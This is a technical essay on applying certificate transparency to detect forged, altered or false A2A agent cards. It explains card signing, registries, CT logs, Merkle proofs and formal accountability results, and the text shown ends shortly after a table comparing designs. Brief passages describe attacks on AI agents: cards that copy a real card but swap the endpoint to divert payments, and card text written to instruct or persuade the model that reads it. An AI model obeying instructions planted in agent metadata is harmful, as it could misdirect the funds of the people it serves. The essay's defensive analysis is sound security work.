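# Certificate transparency as a model for detecting forged or altered AI agent cards

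## Agent cards, the registries that list them, and how they are signed

An agent card is a machine-readable file that gives an AI agent's name, its operator, what it can do, the web address where other software reaches it, and how to log in. The operator writes and publishes the card so that other agents can find the service and hand work to it without a person first setting up the connection. Suppose a company pays its bills through an AI agent, and one of its suppliers, a fictional firm called Alder Paper, starts sending invoices through its own agent. The payment agent finds a card that names Alder Paper as the operator and gives an address to contact. Before paying, it has to check whether the card comes from Alder Paper or from an impostor trying to collect the money.

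Website owners face a similar problem. Browsers trust certain organisations to certify which cryptographic key belongs to which web domain, and occasionally one of them certifies the wrong party. Certificate transparency provides public logs where domain owners can look for certificates that someone obtained in their name without permission. A similar log might let Alder Paper discover a card that it never published. How well this would work depends on how agent cards differ from certificates, starting with what a card contains and who vouches for it.

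### What a card contains

The cards discussed here follow the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, an open standard that lets agents from different companies find each other and delegate tasks. Google released it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. According to Ghumare's two-part developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026 and was still current when the second part appeared in September. In August 2026 the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, where it is a "Growth Stage project" (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports over 150 supporting organisations. Techzine reported that the foundation has a Governing Board for strategy, budget and membership, and a Technical Committee.

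This governance covers the text of the standard. A publisher can put up a card without anyone's approval, and A2A has no equivalent of the web's certificate authorities (the organisations browsers trust).

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines fourteen top-level fields for an agent card. Eight are mandatory: the agent's name, a description, its version number, its capabilities (such as whether it can stream results), the default formats it accepts and returns, a list of skills, and `supportedInterfaces`, an ordered list of addresses where clients can reach it. The other six are optional. Two set out how to log in, one links to documentation, one links to an icon, `provider` names the organisation behind the agent, and `signatures` holds the card's signatures. A publisher can therefore omit `provider` and `signatures`, the two fields that bear most directly on who wrote the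 card.

A short card for the supplier's agent might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Alder Paper Invoicing",
  "description": "Issues and explains invoices for Alder Paper orders.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Alder Paper",
    "url": "https://alderpaper.example"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://agents.alderpaper.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
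    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false },
  "defaultInputModes": ["application/json"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "get-invoice",
    "name": "Get invoice",
    "description": "Returns the invoice for an order number.",
    "tags": ["invoices"]
  }]
}
```

A thief would most want to change the `url` under `supportedInterfaces`, because whoever controls that address receives the payment agent's requests and can reply with their own bank details. The specification requires only a valid HTTPS address in this field, so a card hosted on one domain can direct clients to another.

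Other fields matter because a language model reads them. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, mark four fields as natural language: the name, description, skills and provider. The client's software copies this text into the model's context, the text the model works from, and the model then picks an agent for the job. This happens before the client has exchanged any messages with the agent, and usually with no human watching. Ghumare, advising honest developers, calls the example prompts in the skills field "closer to product copy than to documentation". A dishonest developer can use them to give the model instructions.

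An agent can also have more than one card. A2A lets an agent offer an extended card, which lists more skills, to clients that have logged in. *Card Signing*, a page in the manual for the agent-building framework AG2, describes a server that rewrites its card for each request and signs every version. Two clients can therefore hold different but genuine cards for Alder Paper's agent.

### From the publisher to the client

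The simplest way for a client to get an agent card is to fetch it directly. An A2A agent publishes its card at a fixed path on its domain, which for the supplier would be `https://alderpaper.example/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The client opens an encrypted connection, checks the site's web certificate, and downloads the file. If the check succeeds, the client knows that the card came from whoever controls `alderpaper.example`. But the client must already know that this is the supplier's domain, because a fraudster who controls `alder-paper.example` can obtain a valid certificate for it.

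A client that has no domain to start from needs a registry, a service that collects cards or pointers to them. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a working document in the internet standards process, distinguishes discovery before a task, when the software reads a local file or a fixed address, from discovery during a task, when the agent queries a source because it needs help. A person could have checked the supplier's details during setup in the first case, but in the second the payment agent takes what the registry returns.

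A2A mentions "curated catalogs" as a way to find agents but doesn't define how one should work. A2A Protocol's *agent discovery* guide left a standard interface for registries to future work in 2025, and Ghumare still listed its absence among the protocol's gaps in September 2026. Each registry's operator therefore decides how to curate it. A large buyer might keep a private catalogue of suppliers whose bank details its purchasing staff have confirmed by telephone. The A2A Registry, a community directory, works on the principle "We trust the agent card" and lets anyone whose agent publishes a valid card at the well-known address register it with one call. An entry in the private catalogue is decent evidence that the agent belongs to Alder Paper, whereas an entry in the open directory is evidence only that a well-formed file existed at some address.

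When a registry serves its own copy of a card, the client also depends on the registry to keep that copy unchanged and current. An index that points to the publisher's file avoids part of this dependence. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026), which was at version 0.91 in August 2026, proposes such a scheme for agents, tools and other services. The publisher describes a resource once, on its own domain, and search services index the description. Alder Paper would maintain one file, and any number of search services could point to it.

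The NANDA index, which Ramesh Raskar and colleagues proposed in 2025, holds only a small signed record for each agent, with an identifier and some pointers. The pointers lead to a longer file called AgentFacts, which describes the agent's abilities and addresses and can include signed statements about them from third parties. That file may sit on the publisher's own server or with an outside host, which lets a client read it without revealing its interest to the publisher.

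A registry that stores pointers instead of copies is still vulnerable to intruders. Where an intruder could change the payment address inside a stored copy of Alder Paper's card, an intruder in a pointer index can leave every card alone and change Alder Paper's entry to lead to `alder-paper.example`, a site run by a fraudster. The client then fetches the fraudster's card directly from that site, over a properly certified connection.

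### Hashes, keys and signatures

A digital signature lets a client check a card without trusting the route by which it arrived. Two pieces of cryptography go into it.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins `2cf24dba`, while that of "Hello" begins `185f8db3`. Changing even one letter changes the whole hash, and SHA-256 is designed to make finding two files with the same hash infeasible. Anyone can therefore compare two files by their hashes and treat the files as identical if the hashes match.

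Signing also uses a key pair, which is two mathematically linked large numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches both the key and the file, but cannot use the public key to make new signatures. With a method such as ES256, which A2A's documentation uses in its examples, a successful check shows that someone who held the private key signed exactly these bytes.

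Nothing in that arithmetic mentions Alder Paper. The link between a public key and a company has to come from somewhere else.

### How A2A signs a card

"Exactly these bytes" is an awkward condition for JSON, the text format of agent cards. JSON attaches no meaning to the order of an object's fields or to the spacing between them, so two programs can write the same card as two different strings of characters. The specification's answer is a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing each card, which signer and verifier compute separately. The publisher proceeds as follows:

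1. Drop the default values. A default is what software assumes when a field is missing, such as an empty list. Mandatory fields stay in even when they are empty, and so do fields of a type marked optional if the publisher set them explicitly. Other fields go if they hold only the default.
2. Leave out the `signatures` field, since a signature cannot cover itself.
3. Write the rest in canonical form, following a published standard, RFC 8785. It sorts the field names, fixes how to write numbers and text, and strips the spacing.
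4. Write a short header that names the signing method (`alg`) and an identifier for the key (`kid`). The header may also give a web address (`jku`) at which clients can download the public key.
5. Encode the header and the canonical card as plain characters, join them with a full stop, and sign the result with the private key.
6. Attach the encoded header and the signature to the card.

The client reads the header and looks up the public key by its identifier, either at the address in the header or in a store of keys it already trusts. It then repeats the first three steps on the card it received and checks the signature against the result.

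Suppose that Alder Paper's server writes part of its card like this:

```json
{"name": "Alder Paper Invoicing", "description": "Issues invoices.",
 "capabilities": {"streaming": false, "extensions": []}}
```

A registry loads the card into a database and later hands it out in this shape:

```json
{
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false },
  "description": "Issues invoices.",
  "name": "Alder Paper Invoicing"
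}
```

The two have the same meaning and different hashes, so a signature over the raw text of the first would fail on the second. Under the A2A rules both reduce to one line:

```json
{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},"description":"Issues invoices.","name":"Alder Paper Invoicing"}
```

The empty `extensions` list is omitted because it is only a default value. The `streaming` value stays, even though it is `false`, because the publisher set it explicitly. A signature over this line is valid for both versions and fails if anyone changes even one word of the description.

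Programmers can make several mistakes when preparing a card for hashing, and each makes a genuine card look tampered with. Rust and Python order fields differently, which is why Common Agent Runtime's *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a software package for connecting to A2A agents, uses the canonical form. Dropping defaults is harder to get right. The specification sets out which defaults to keep, but its summary of the signing procedure mentions only the rule to remove properties with default values. Someone who followed the summary alone would delete `"streaming": false` and compute a different hash. A verifier that fills in every empty field when it loads a card would also compute a different hash. The specification's sample card contains a field called `security` where the field table has `securityRequirements`, so software that rebuilds a card from the fields it recognises would lose that field.

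A failed check is therefore weaker evidence of an attack than it may seem. In AG2's framework, an altered card, a wrong key and a forbidden signing method all produce the same message, "No valid signature found". The manual tells developers to treat any failure as a hard stop. That protects the payment agent, but a monitoring system that counted every failure as a forgery would raise many false alarms.

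### Which keys to trust

Signing is optional in A2A, though the specification recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. In AG2, signing and verification are both off until a developer turns them on. Once a client has a verifier, it rejects every unsigned card, because an attacker could otherwise defeat the check by deleting the signature. This complicates adoption, since a payment agent that requires signatures cannot deal with suppliers that have not started signing, and making exceptions for them would let attackers bypass the check again.

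The header of a signed card can contain the address of the key that verifies it, and whoever writes the card also writes the header. A fraudster can therefore generate a key pair, sign a card that names Alder Paper as the provider, and include the address of a public key hosted on the fraudster's own site. A client that uses the key at that address will find that the signature is valid.

A signature lets a client verify that a card, in the specification's words, "originates from the claimed provider" only if the client already knows which key is the provider's. Ghumare says more carefully that signing establishes the card's integrity but not identity, so the client has to decide separately whether to deal with the organisation behind the key. AG2 likewise leaves the developer to supply the function that looks up keys and a list of acceptable signing methods, and the framework does not check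 whose keys they are.

The payment agent's owners can settle the question by getting Alder Paper's public key through a channel they already trust, such as the people who negotiated the contract, and storing it. This works well for twenty suppliers but badly for agents that meet in the middle of a task. The agent can instead accept only keys from `alderpaper.example`, but then its trust again depends on control of the domain and on the domain's web certificate. Services such as Sigstore and the Agent Name Service tie signatures to accounts or domains by other means.

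Once the client has the right key, it can use the signature to check a card wherever it got it, including from a cache or registry, whereas a secure connection protects the card only during a single transfer. AG2's client therefore checks cards from a registry or from its own disk as strictly as freshly downloaded ones. A publisher can also attach two signatures while it changes keys, so that clients with either the old key or the new one continue to work.

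However, a signed card need not show when it was issued or when it expires, because neither the card's mandatory fields nor those of the signature header include these dates. If Alder Paper moves its agent to a new address and gives up the old one, the previous card still verifies for as long as clients accept the key. A registry could keep serving that card, through neglect or on purpose. The specification forbids the use of expired or revoked keys, but its signing rules give clients no way to learn that a publisher has revoked one.

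### Forged, altered and false cards

A card can mislead the payment agent in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

A forged card is one that somebody publishes in another party's name without permission. The fraudster at `alder-paper.example` copies the supplier's card word for word, changes the payment agent's endpoint address to their own server, and registers the result in an open directory. Alder Paper's own card is unchanged. Ghumare uses the term "shadowing" for copying a trusted card and changing only the endpoint address. The forged card is well-formed, and its web certificate is valid for the domain that hosts it. It may even have a valid signature, but from the wrong key.

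An altered card is a genuine card that someone has changed without the publisher's permission, whether on the publisher's server, in a registry, or on the way to the client. Suppose an intruder in a registry replaces `agents.alderpaper.example` with another address in the stored copy. If Alder Paper signed the card, and the payment agent has Alder Paper's public key and requires a signature, the check fails and the payment stops. The check also fails if the intruder changes the card on Alder Paper's web server, provided the private key is kept elsewhere, as AG2's manual recommends. An intruder who also obtains the private key can sign the altered card, and it will look genuine to every client.

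A false card comes from the publisher it names, but its claims are untrue. Alder Paper might write that an outside auditor checks each invoice before it goes out, when no auditor exists. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that a correctly signed card may contain deceptive claims about abilities, or text meant to persuade a model to choose it. Signatures don't help here, because they verify only who wrote the card and whether it has changed since.

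Guirao Aguilera and colleagues instead divide the field by attacker, into malicious providers, who set up a domain in order to deceive, and compromised legitimate ones, whose domain an attacker has taken over. Cards from compromised providers are altered ones. A malicious provider may lie about its own services under its own name, which makes its card false, or call itself Alder Paper, which makes its card forged. Alder Paper would immediately recognise the forged card, but it has no special knowledge with which to expose the false one.

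But Alder Paper has to see the forged card first. A client that rejects the card protects only itself, and A2A's verification procedure includes no step for notifying the company named on it. The forgery stays on a domain the supplier has no reason to visit, or in a directory it has never heard of, and continues to fool clients that check less carefully.

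## How certificate transparency exposes a wrongly issued web certificate

Until the 2010s, the owner of a web domain was in much the same position as Alder Paper. An attacker could present a fraudulent certificate for the domain to other people's browsers, and the owner had nowhere to look for it. Under certificate transparency, CAs now enter the certificates they issue in public logs that owners can check, and the major browsers refuse certificates that lack the logs' signatures.

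### Any CA can certify any domain

When the payment agent connects to `alderpaper.example`, its software checks the site's certificate by following a chain of signatures. An intermediate CA should have signed the website's certificate, and a root CA should have signed the intermediate's. The software comes with a list of trusted roots, and it accepts a chain that ends at any of them.

In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz (2026) counts hundreds of root CAs and regards each as a single point of failure. Even if Alder Paper buys all its certificates from one careful CA, a careless CA could issue another certificate for `alderpaper.example`, and clients would accept it. Root CAs follow common rules, undergo yearly audits and list their intermediates in a public database, but none of these measures alerts Alder Paper when somebody else obtains a certificate in its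 name.

In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and issued hundreds of fraudulent certificates. One was for `*.google.com`, a wildcard that covers every name directly under `google.com`. Anyone who held its private key and could redirect a victim's traffic, for instance by controlling the local network, could pose as a Google site without triggering a browser warning. The security company Encryption Consulting points out that no public record of issued certificates existed then, which made such certificates hard for domain owners and browser makers to notice promptly. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted CAs, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

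This weakness still exists. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes how a security researcher reported that the private keys for eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, another CA, had been compromised. Chrome blocked the eight keys, which also blocked every certificate that depended on them.

After the DigiNotar breach, engineers at Google designed a system that leaves the CAs' power to issue certificates intact but makes their use of it visible. In 2012 they submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The IETF published the final version as *RFC 6962* in 2013.

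### From issue to revocation

Suppose an attacker tricks a fictional CA, Harbour Trust, into certifying the attacker's key for `agents.alderpaper.example`, the address where the supplier's agent takes requests. With that certificate and some control over the network, the attacker could intercept the payment agent's messages and reply with false bank details, even though Alder Paper's card would still be genuine.

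Harbour Trust first creates a pre-certificate, which has all the fields of the final certificate plus a marker that makes clients reject it. The final certificate will contain signatures from the logs, so the logs need something to sign before that certificate exists.

The CA sends the pre-certificate to several logs. Each log checks that the chain of signatures leads to a root it accepts and replies with a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The SCT identifies the log and gives the time of submission, and its signature also covers the contents of the certificate. The SCT is the log's promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay, which is typically up to 24 hours. Harbour Trust copies the SCTs into the final certificate and delivers it to the attacker.

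A dishonest CA could skip the logs, but the major browsers would reject the certificate because it would have no SCTs. An attacker who wants those browsers to accept a certificate therefore has to use one that the public can see.

A browser that receives the finished certificate checks the usual chain, then verifies the SCTs with log keys it already holds, without contacting the logs. The certificate can therefore work before any log has published it. With a 24-hour merge delay, the attacker may have most of a day before anyone else can find the entry.

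Once a log has added the certificate, monitors can read it. A monitor downloads all new entries, checks that the log has removed nothing, and compares the domain names with those its customers have asked it to watch. Anyone can run a monitor, but most domain owners can use a commercial service. Encryption Consulting advises owners to look for new certificates on their own domains, CAs they have not authorised, unusual validity periods, and subdomains they don't recognise. The Harbour Trust certificate would trigger an alert for an unauthorised CA if Alder Paper had told the monitor which CAs it uses.

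The monitor cannot determine whether the certificate is fraudulent. Alder Paper might have changed CAs last week, or a developer there might have ordered a certificate without telling anyone. Treitz notes that deciding this depends on what the customer knows. If nobody at Alder Paper asked for the certificate, the company complains to Harbour Trust, which should revoke it. The certificate is good evidence for the complaint because it bears the CA's signature. Browser makers can also block a certificate, and they can stop trusting a CA that has issued others like it, as they did with Symantec.

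That evidence does not necessarily mean that the CA did anything wrong. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) describes attacks on the national domains of Ghana (`.gh`), Sierra Leone (`.sl`) and American Samoa (`.as`). Attackers took over the systems behind these domains, altered the records that direct traffic to websites, and obtained certificates for several Google domains and for those of other organisations. Google blocked the certificates for its own domains in Chrome and got the CAs to revoke them. It then used the logs to find certificates for the other organisations' domains and blocked those too. Google had no reason to believe that the CAs were at fault. A CA checks whether the applicant controls the domain, and the attackers temporarily controlled these domains.

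Certificate transparency would not have stopped Harbour Trust from issuing the certificate, and the logs would have accepted it without any check that Alder Paper wanted it. Apple requires each log its devices trust to accept all the root CAs in Apple's list. A log may reject certificates that have expired, that a CA has revoked, or that are not for web servers, but its operator does not have to consult the domain's owner. A log would also accept a certificate for `alder-paper.example`, the impostor's domain, because the impostor controls it. Alder Paper would find that entry only if its monitor also searched for similar names.

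The check on the chain of signatures ties each entry to a known CA, which stops strangers from filling the log with junk. Agent cards have no such chain, so anyone who runs a log of cards needs another rule for what to admit.

### Merkle trees and their two proofs

A public list is of little use if its operator can secretly delete entries, so the logs use a Merkle tree to prevent this. The tree reduces a list of any length to a single hash. Short proofs can then show that this hash covers a particular certificate or an earlier state of the list.

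For example, a log with eight certificates hashes each one to get h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains.

```text
                         root
                 /                  \
             h1234                  h5678
            /     \                /     \
         h12       h34          h56       h78
        /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
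       h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

In RFC 6962 the hash function is SHA-256, and the log puts a different byte in front of the data at the two kinds of step:

```text
entry:   h3  = SHA-256(0x00 || certificate 3)
pair:    h34 = SHA-256(0x01 || h3 || h4)
```

The double bar means "joined end to end". The extra bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a certificate. Changing one letter of certificate 3 changes h3, and therefore h34, h1234 and the root. From time to time the log signs a statement of its current size and root hash. This statement is a checkpoint, which the standard calls a signed tree head.

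**An inclusion proof** shows that a given certificate is in the tree. Suppose that the certificate from Harbour Trust is entry 3, and that someone who holds a copy of it, along with the checkpoint, wants to know whether the log really contains it. The log supplies three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The person checking makes four calculations, in which H stands for the pair step above:

```text
h3    = SHA-256(0x00 || certificate 3)
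h34   = H(h3, h4)
h1234 = H(h12, h34)
root  = H(h1234, h5678)
```

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, the certificate is in the tree. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2012), the draft that became the standard, defines the proof as the list of additional hashes needed to compute the root. A log operator who had left the certificate out would have to find three hashes that lead to the right root, which SHA-256 makes infeasible.

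The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each doubling of the log adds one level. For a log with n entries, the length is at most the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded up:

```text
length = ⌈log2(n)⌉

n = 8              3 hashes
n = 1,000,000     20 hashes
n = 2,000,000,000 31 hashes
```

A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so the proof for a log with a million entries is 640 bytes long.

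**A consistency proof** shows that the log has only grown. Say that a monitor saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries, and now receives one for eight. A tree whose size is not a power of two puts the largest possible power of two on the left, so the six-entry tree had four entries on the left and two on the right. Its root was H(h1234, h56). The log now supplies h1234, h56 and h78, and the monitor uses them to compute both roots:

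```text
old root = H(h1234, h56)
new root = H(h1234, H(h56, h78))
```

The first result must match the saved checkpoint and the second must match the new one. Because h1234 and h56 go into both calculations, the first six entries are the same in both trees. If the operator had replaced certificate 3 in the meantime, the two roots would require different values of h1234, but the proof contains only one. A consistency proof for a tree of n entries needs at most ⌈log2(n)⌉ + 1 hashes. The maximum for eight entries is four, which occurs when the earlier tree had seven.

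A monitor that downloads the whole log can also rebuild the tree from the entries and compare its root with the checkpoint. This matters because a consistency proof contains only hashes, which can show that the old entries are unchanged but not what the new ones are.

### How a dishonest log could hide an entry

Both proofs depend on the checkpoint that a particular person holds. This leaves a dishonest operator with two ways to cheat.

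In an omission attack, the operator signs an SCT for the certificate but never adds the certificate to the tree. The victim's browser accepts the SCT, while the monitors download a consistent tree that does not contain the certificate. Once the merge delay had passed, anyone with both the SCT and a later checkpoint could expose the operator by requesting an inclusion proof, which the log could not produce. But the victim, who has the SCT, doesn't suspect anything, and the monitors don't know the SCT exists.

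Browsers could close this gap by requesting an inclusion proof for every certificate they receive, but this would tell the log's operator which sites each person visits. Treitz found that no major browser does this check, for reasons of privacy and efficiency. Chrome instead uses SCT auditing, in which a small sample of SCTs is checked centrally.

In a split view, the operator keeps two trees. It shows the victim a tree with the Harbour Trust certificate as entry 3, and shows the monitors a tree with a harmless certificate in its place. Both receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs, as long as the operator extends the trees separately and always shows each audience the same tree. Two signed checkpoints with the same size and different roots would prove the fraud, but somebody has to compare them. Researchers have proposed that clients exchange checkpoints, which they call gossip, and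 some newer logs have independent witnesses sign each checkpoint.

A log operator would not need the second tree to deceive today's browsers. A split view deceives clients that request an inclusion proof, and a browser that only reads SCTs never requests one. The operator could leave the certificate out of the log instead, which is easier and works just as well.

Hiding a certificate from the public would still take several parties, because browsers require SCTs from at least two log operators. Hardenize, a company that monitors websites' security, described the threat as a CA colluding with two operators, or with fewer if the CA runs a log itself, as some do. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026) found in April 2026 that Sectigo got its SCTs from one Google log and one of its own, and that DigiCert likewise used only its own logs and Google's. With those logs, either CA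 would need only one accomplice to hide a certificate. Hardenize also noted that hiding one could take less conspiracy if a government compelled every party in its territory, or if several logs shared a software flaw.

Browser makers watch for such behaviour. Apple forbids logs from presenting conflicting views to different parties or at different times. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), Chrome's monitoring system tests whether logs are available, include certificates as promised, and keep their trees consistent. Browsers can remove a failing log from their lists, after which they no longer accept its new SCTs. This deters operators that want to stay in business, though it depends on the browser maker's monitor receiving the same tree as the victim.

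### What browsers require

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* bases the number of SCTs a certificate needs on its lifetime. A certificate valid for up to 180 days needs SCTs from two different logs, and one valid for longer needs three. At least two of the SCTs must come from logs run by different operators, and at least one must come from a log that is still in good standing when the browser checks. Treitz reports the same counts for Firefox and Safari.

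In Treitz's comparison, Chrome and Firefox each trust only seven log operators, and Safari trusts eight. These operators run many more logs than there are operators because they usually divide their logs by certificate expiry date to keep each one manageable. ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search*, a third-party search service, lists 84 active logs. It has collected 127.4 billion log entries for 30.1 billion certificates. There are more entries than certificates because most certificates appear in more than one log, and often as both a pre-certificate and a final certificate.

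Chrome requires SCTs for all public certificates issued after April 2018. Firefox began requiring them much later, in version 135 on desktop computers and version 145 on Android, according to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*. Chrome stops checking SCTs if it has gone 70 days without a fresh list of logs. Otherwise, an old copy of Chrome would reject valid certificates because its list lacked the newer logs. People whose copy is that out of date therefore lose the protection.

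Until 15 June 2026, CAs were allowed to issue certificates without logging them, although Chrome would refuse those certificates. DigiCert told its customers that Google now requires CAs to submit all pre-certificates and final certificates for websites to at least one log, and that DigiCert would log even its test certificates. The rule helps Alder Paper because the payment agent, unlike Chrome, may not check SCTs, so an attacker who targets only such software could use an unlogged certificate. A CA that follows the rule will log the certificate anyway, but a CA under an attacker's control may not. To get the same protection as someone using Chrome, the payment agent's owners would need to have their software check SCTs.

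### The logs in late 2026

Browsers still follow version 1 of the protocol, in RFC 6962. In December 2021 the IETF published RFC 9162, which *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Stradling, 2021) presents as a replacement for the older standard, but Treitz knows of no implementation that has adopted it. Operators instead changed how logs store and deliver their data, a change that came from outside the IETF's revision.

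A log built to RFC 6962 serves requests from a live database. As the logs grew to billions of entries, monitors that tried to download them overloaded the databases. Operators then limited how fast anyone could read the logs, which slowed the detection of wrongly issued certificates, the logs' main purpose. Encryption Consulting adds that logs under heavy load sometimes came close to missing the 24-hour deadline for adding certificates.

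The newer design, the static CT API, publishes the log as ordinary files called tiles, each holding 256 entries. The operator can put them on cheap storage and let standard web caches deliver them. Monitors download the tiles they lack and compute the hashes they need, so the log no longer has to answer individual queries. Filippo Valsorda designed the API with help from others, including the non-profit CA Let's Encrypt. He put the cost of running Tuscolo, the first such log, at about $10,000 a year, according to the newsletter publisher Feisty Duck. The hope was that lower costs would attract new operators, and IPng Networks, a small independent company, soon joined.

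Static logs also shorten the wait, because Chrome and Apple allow them a merge delay of at most one minute, compared with 24 hours for older logs. Sunlight, the software behind Tuscolo, goes further and adds a certificate to the tree before it returns the SCT. *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that during an overload on the night of 8 August 2026, Tuscolo rejected most submissions for half an hour but added every certificate it had accepted within its 60-second limit. An honestly run log of this kind rejects certificates when it is overloaded instead of issuing SCTs for certificates it may not add on time. A dishonest operator can still run altered software that signs an SCT without adding the certificate.

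Chrome introduced static logs cautiously. DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, announced that from March 2025 Chrome would accept SCTs from static logs if at least one other SCT came from an RFC 6962 log. Chrome set this condition partly because the new software had never run under a full load, and partly because monitors that could read only the old format would have missed any certificate that appeared solely in static logs. In November, DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping the condition because three operators had by then approved static logs and many large monitors could read them. The condition no longer appears in Chrome's policy. Apple still had it in April 2026, according to a Sectigo engineer who replied to Valsorda's post about the dashboard.

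Let's Encrypt has moved completely to static logs, with two in production, Sycamore and Willow. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) set 30 November 2025 as the last day the old logs would accept entries and 28 February 2026 as their shutdown date. Most other large CAs were slower. Valsorda's figures from April show them relying mainly on logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo, and Google's own CA expected to start using static logs only in the second half of the year.

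A larger change now under way would remove the gap between the promise and the entry. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) sets out a plan for Merkle Tree Certificates. Quantum-resistant signatures are much longer than today's, so sending a chain of them plus several SCTs would slow every connection. Under the new scheme, a CA puts its certificates in a Merkle tree and signs only the tree's root, which may cover millions of them. The website then sends the browser an inclusion proof instead of the chain of signatures. A CA could not issue a certificate without entering it in the tree, and the browser would check inclusion without telling anyone which site the user had visited.

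This deals with omission but not, by itself, with split views, since a CA could sign the roots of two different trees. Google's plan includes "mirroring cosigners", outside parties that keep a copy of the CA's tree and add their own signatures to its root. In February 2026, Google and the network company Cloudflare were testing the certificates on live traffic, with a conventional certificate as a fallback for each. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects them in production by the end of 2027.

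## What formal proofs say about who can be held to account

Under certificate transparency, Alder Paper learns of a bad certificate only if the CA submits it, the logs publish it, and a monitor reports it. A formal model can show which of these parties must be honest for the right culprit to be blamed. In September 2026, Treitz and Robert Künnemann published the most detailed model of the system so far, and the first in which CAs, logs and monitors can all be dishonest.

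### What the model contains

The researchers used Tamarin, a program that searches for a proof that a protocol has a certain property, or for an attack that breaks it. The analyst writes the protocol as rules, such as "a log that receives a valid pre-certificate returns an SCT", and Tamarin's analysis covers every sequence of steps the rules allow. The proofs took about five hours in total on one ordinary processor, and the researchers had to guide six of the proofs partly by hand.

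The attacker in the model controls the network and can read, block, change or invent any message. The attacker can also take over any party that the analyst has not declared honest and obtain its private keys. But the cryptography never fails. A dishonest log can sign SCTs for anything and keep any number of different trees, but it cannot forge an inclusion or consistency proof. Treitz and Künnemann assume this last limit, citing Cheval and colleagues, who proved the tree structure secure with another tool.

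The researchers start from authenticity, the property that whenever a browser accepts a certificate, the domain's owner has confirmed that its contents are true. Tamarin finds two ways to break this. A dishonest CA can sign a false certificate itself, or a dishonest root CA can certify a bogus intermediate that signs one. Logs don't prevent either, so the researchers look for a weaker property they call accountable authenticity, which requires that if a browser accepts a false certificate, the evidence shows who caused it.

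### Who counts as a cause

The definition of blame comes from Morio and Künnemann (2020), in *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants*, who adapted it from earlier work. It does not require finding every dishonest party. That would be impossible, since a dishonest party may send exactly the messages that an honest one would. A group of parties is to blame if it meets three conditions:

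1. The property failed, and everyone in the group broke the protocol.
2. The same failure would still have happened if everyone outside the group had behaved honestly.
3. No smaller part of the group would have been enough.

Morio and Künnemann give the example of a database that a manager can open alone but two employees can open only if both sign the request. If the two employees leak the data, they are jointly to blame. If the manager leaks it with one employee's help, only the manager is to blame, because the manager could have done it alone.

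This list of culprits depends on everything that happened, and no participant can see all of it. A protocol provides accountability if the participants can run tests that always produce exactly this list, without omitting a culprit, including an innocent party or reporting a failure when nothing has failed.

The requirement never to accuse an innocent party is hard to meet. Suppose an attacker records an honest log's response from before it added a certificate, then replays it to a monitor a week later. The monitor would wrongly conclude that the log had broken its promise to add the certificate. Treitz and Künnemann therefore assume that logs respond over a secure connection, as real logs do.

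When a browser accepts a false certificate, a CA is responsible. If the public database of intermediates lists the CA that signed the certificate, the tests identify that CA as the culprit. Otherwise, they identify the root CA that certified the intermediate without declaring it. A log operator that later hides the certificate is not a cause, because the CA could have issued it even if the operator had been honest.

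In the proofs, logs are judged by a separate property, transparency. It means that once a browser has accepted a certificate, anyone who looks for it in the logs that signed its SCTs will find it. Plain certificate transparency guarantees this only if the logs are honest, and only after the merge delay.

### Five designs compared

Treitz and Künnemann began with certificates alone and added one mechanism at a time. Their results are as follows.

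| Design | Who must be honest for the right CA to get the blame | Attack if they are not | Can an honest monitor blame a cheating log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates without logs | An outside checker who knows the true key | A CA signs a false certificate and nobody compares it with the truth | There are no logs |
| Plain certificate transparency | The logs and the monitor | The logs hide the certificate from the monitor | No |
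| SCT auditing: browsers send a monitor the certificates they received | The monitor | The monitor ignores the certificate | Yes |
| Gossip: browsers send a monitor the checkpoints they received | The logs and the monitor | A log shows the monitor a tree without the certificate | Yes |
| SCT auditing with receipts: the monitor also signs for each certificate | No CA, log or monitor | None found; the model has a proof | Yes |

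The outside checker in the first row could be a person who telephones the website's owner and compares keys. This would expose any dishonest CA, but the checker would have to be available for every certificate, and every client would have to trust the checker. In certificate transparency, monitors do the checking instead, and they can use a public list.

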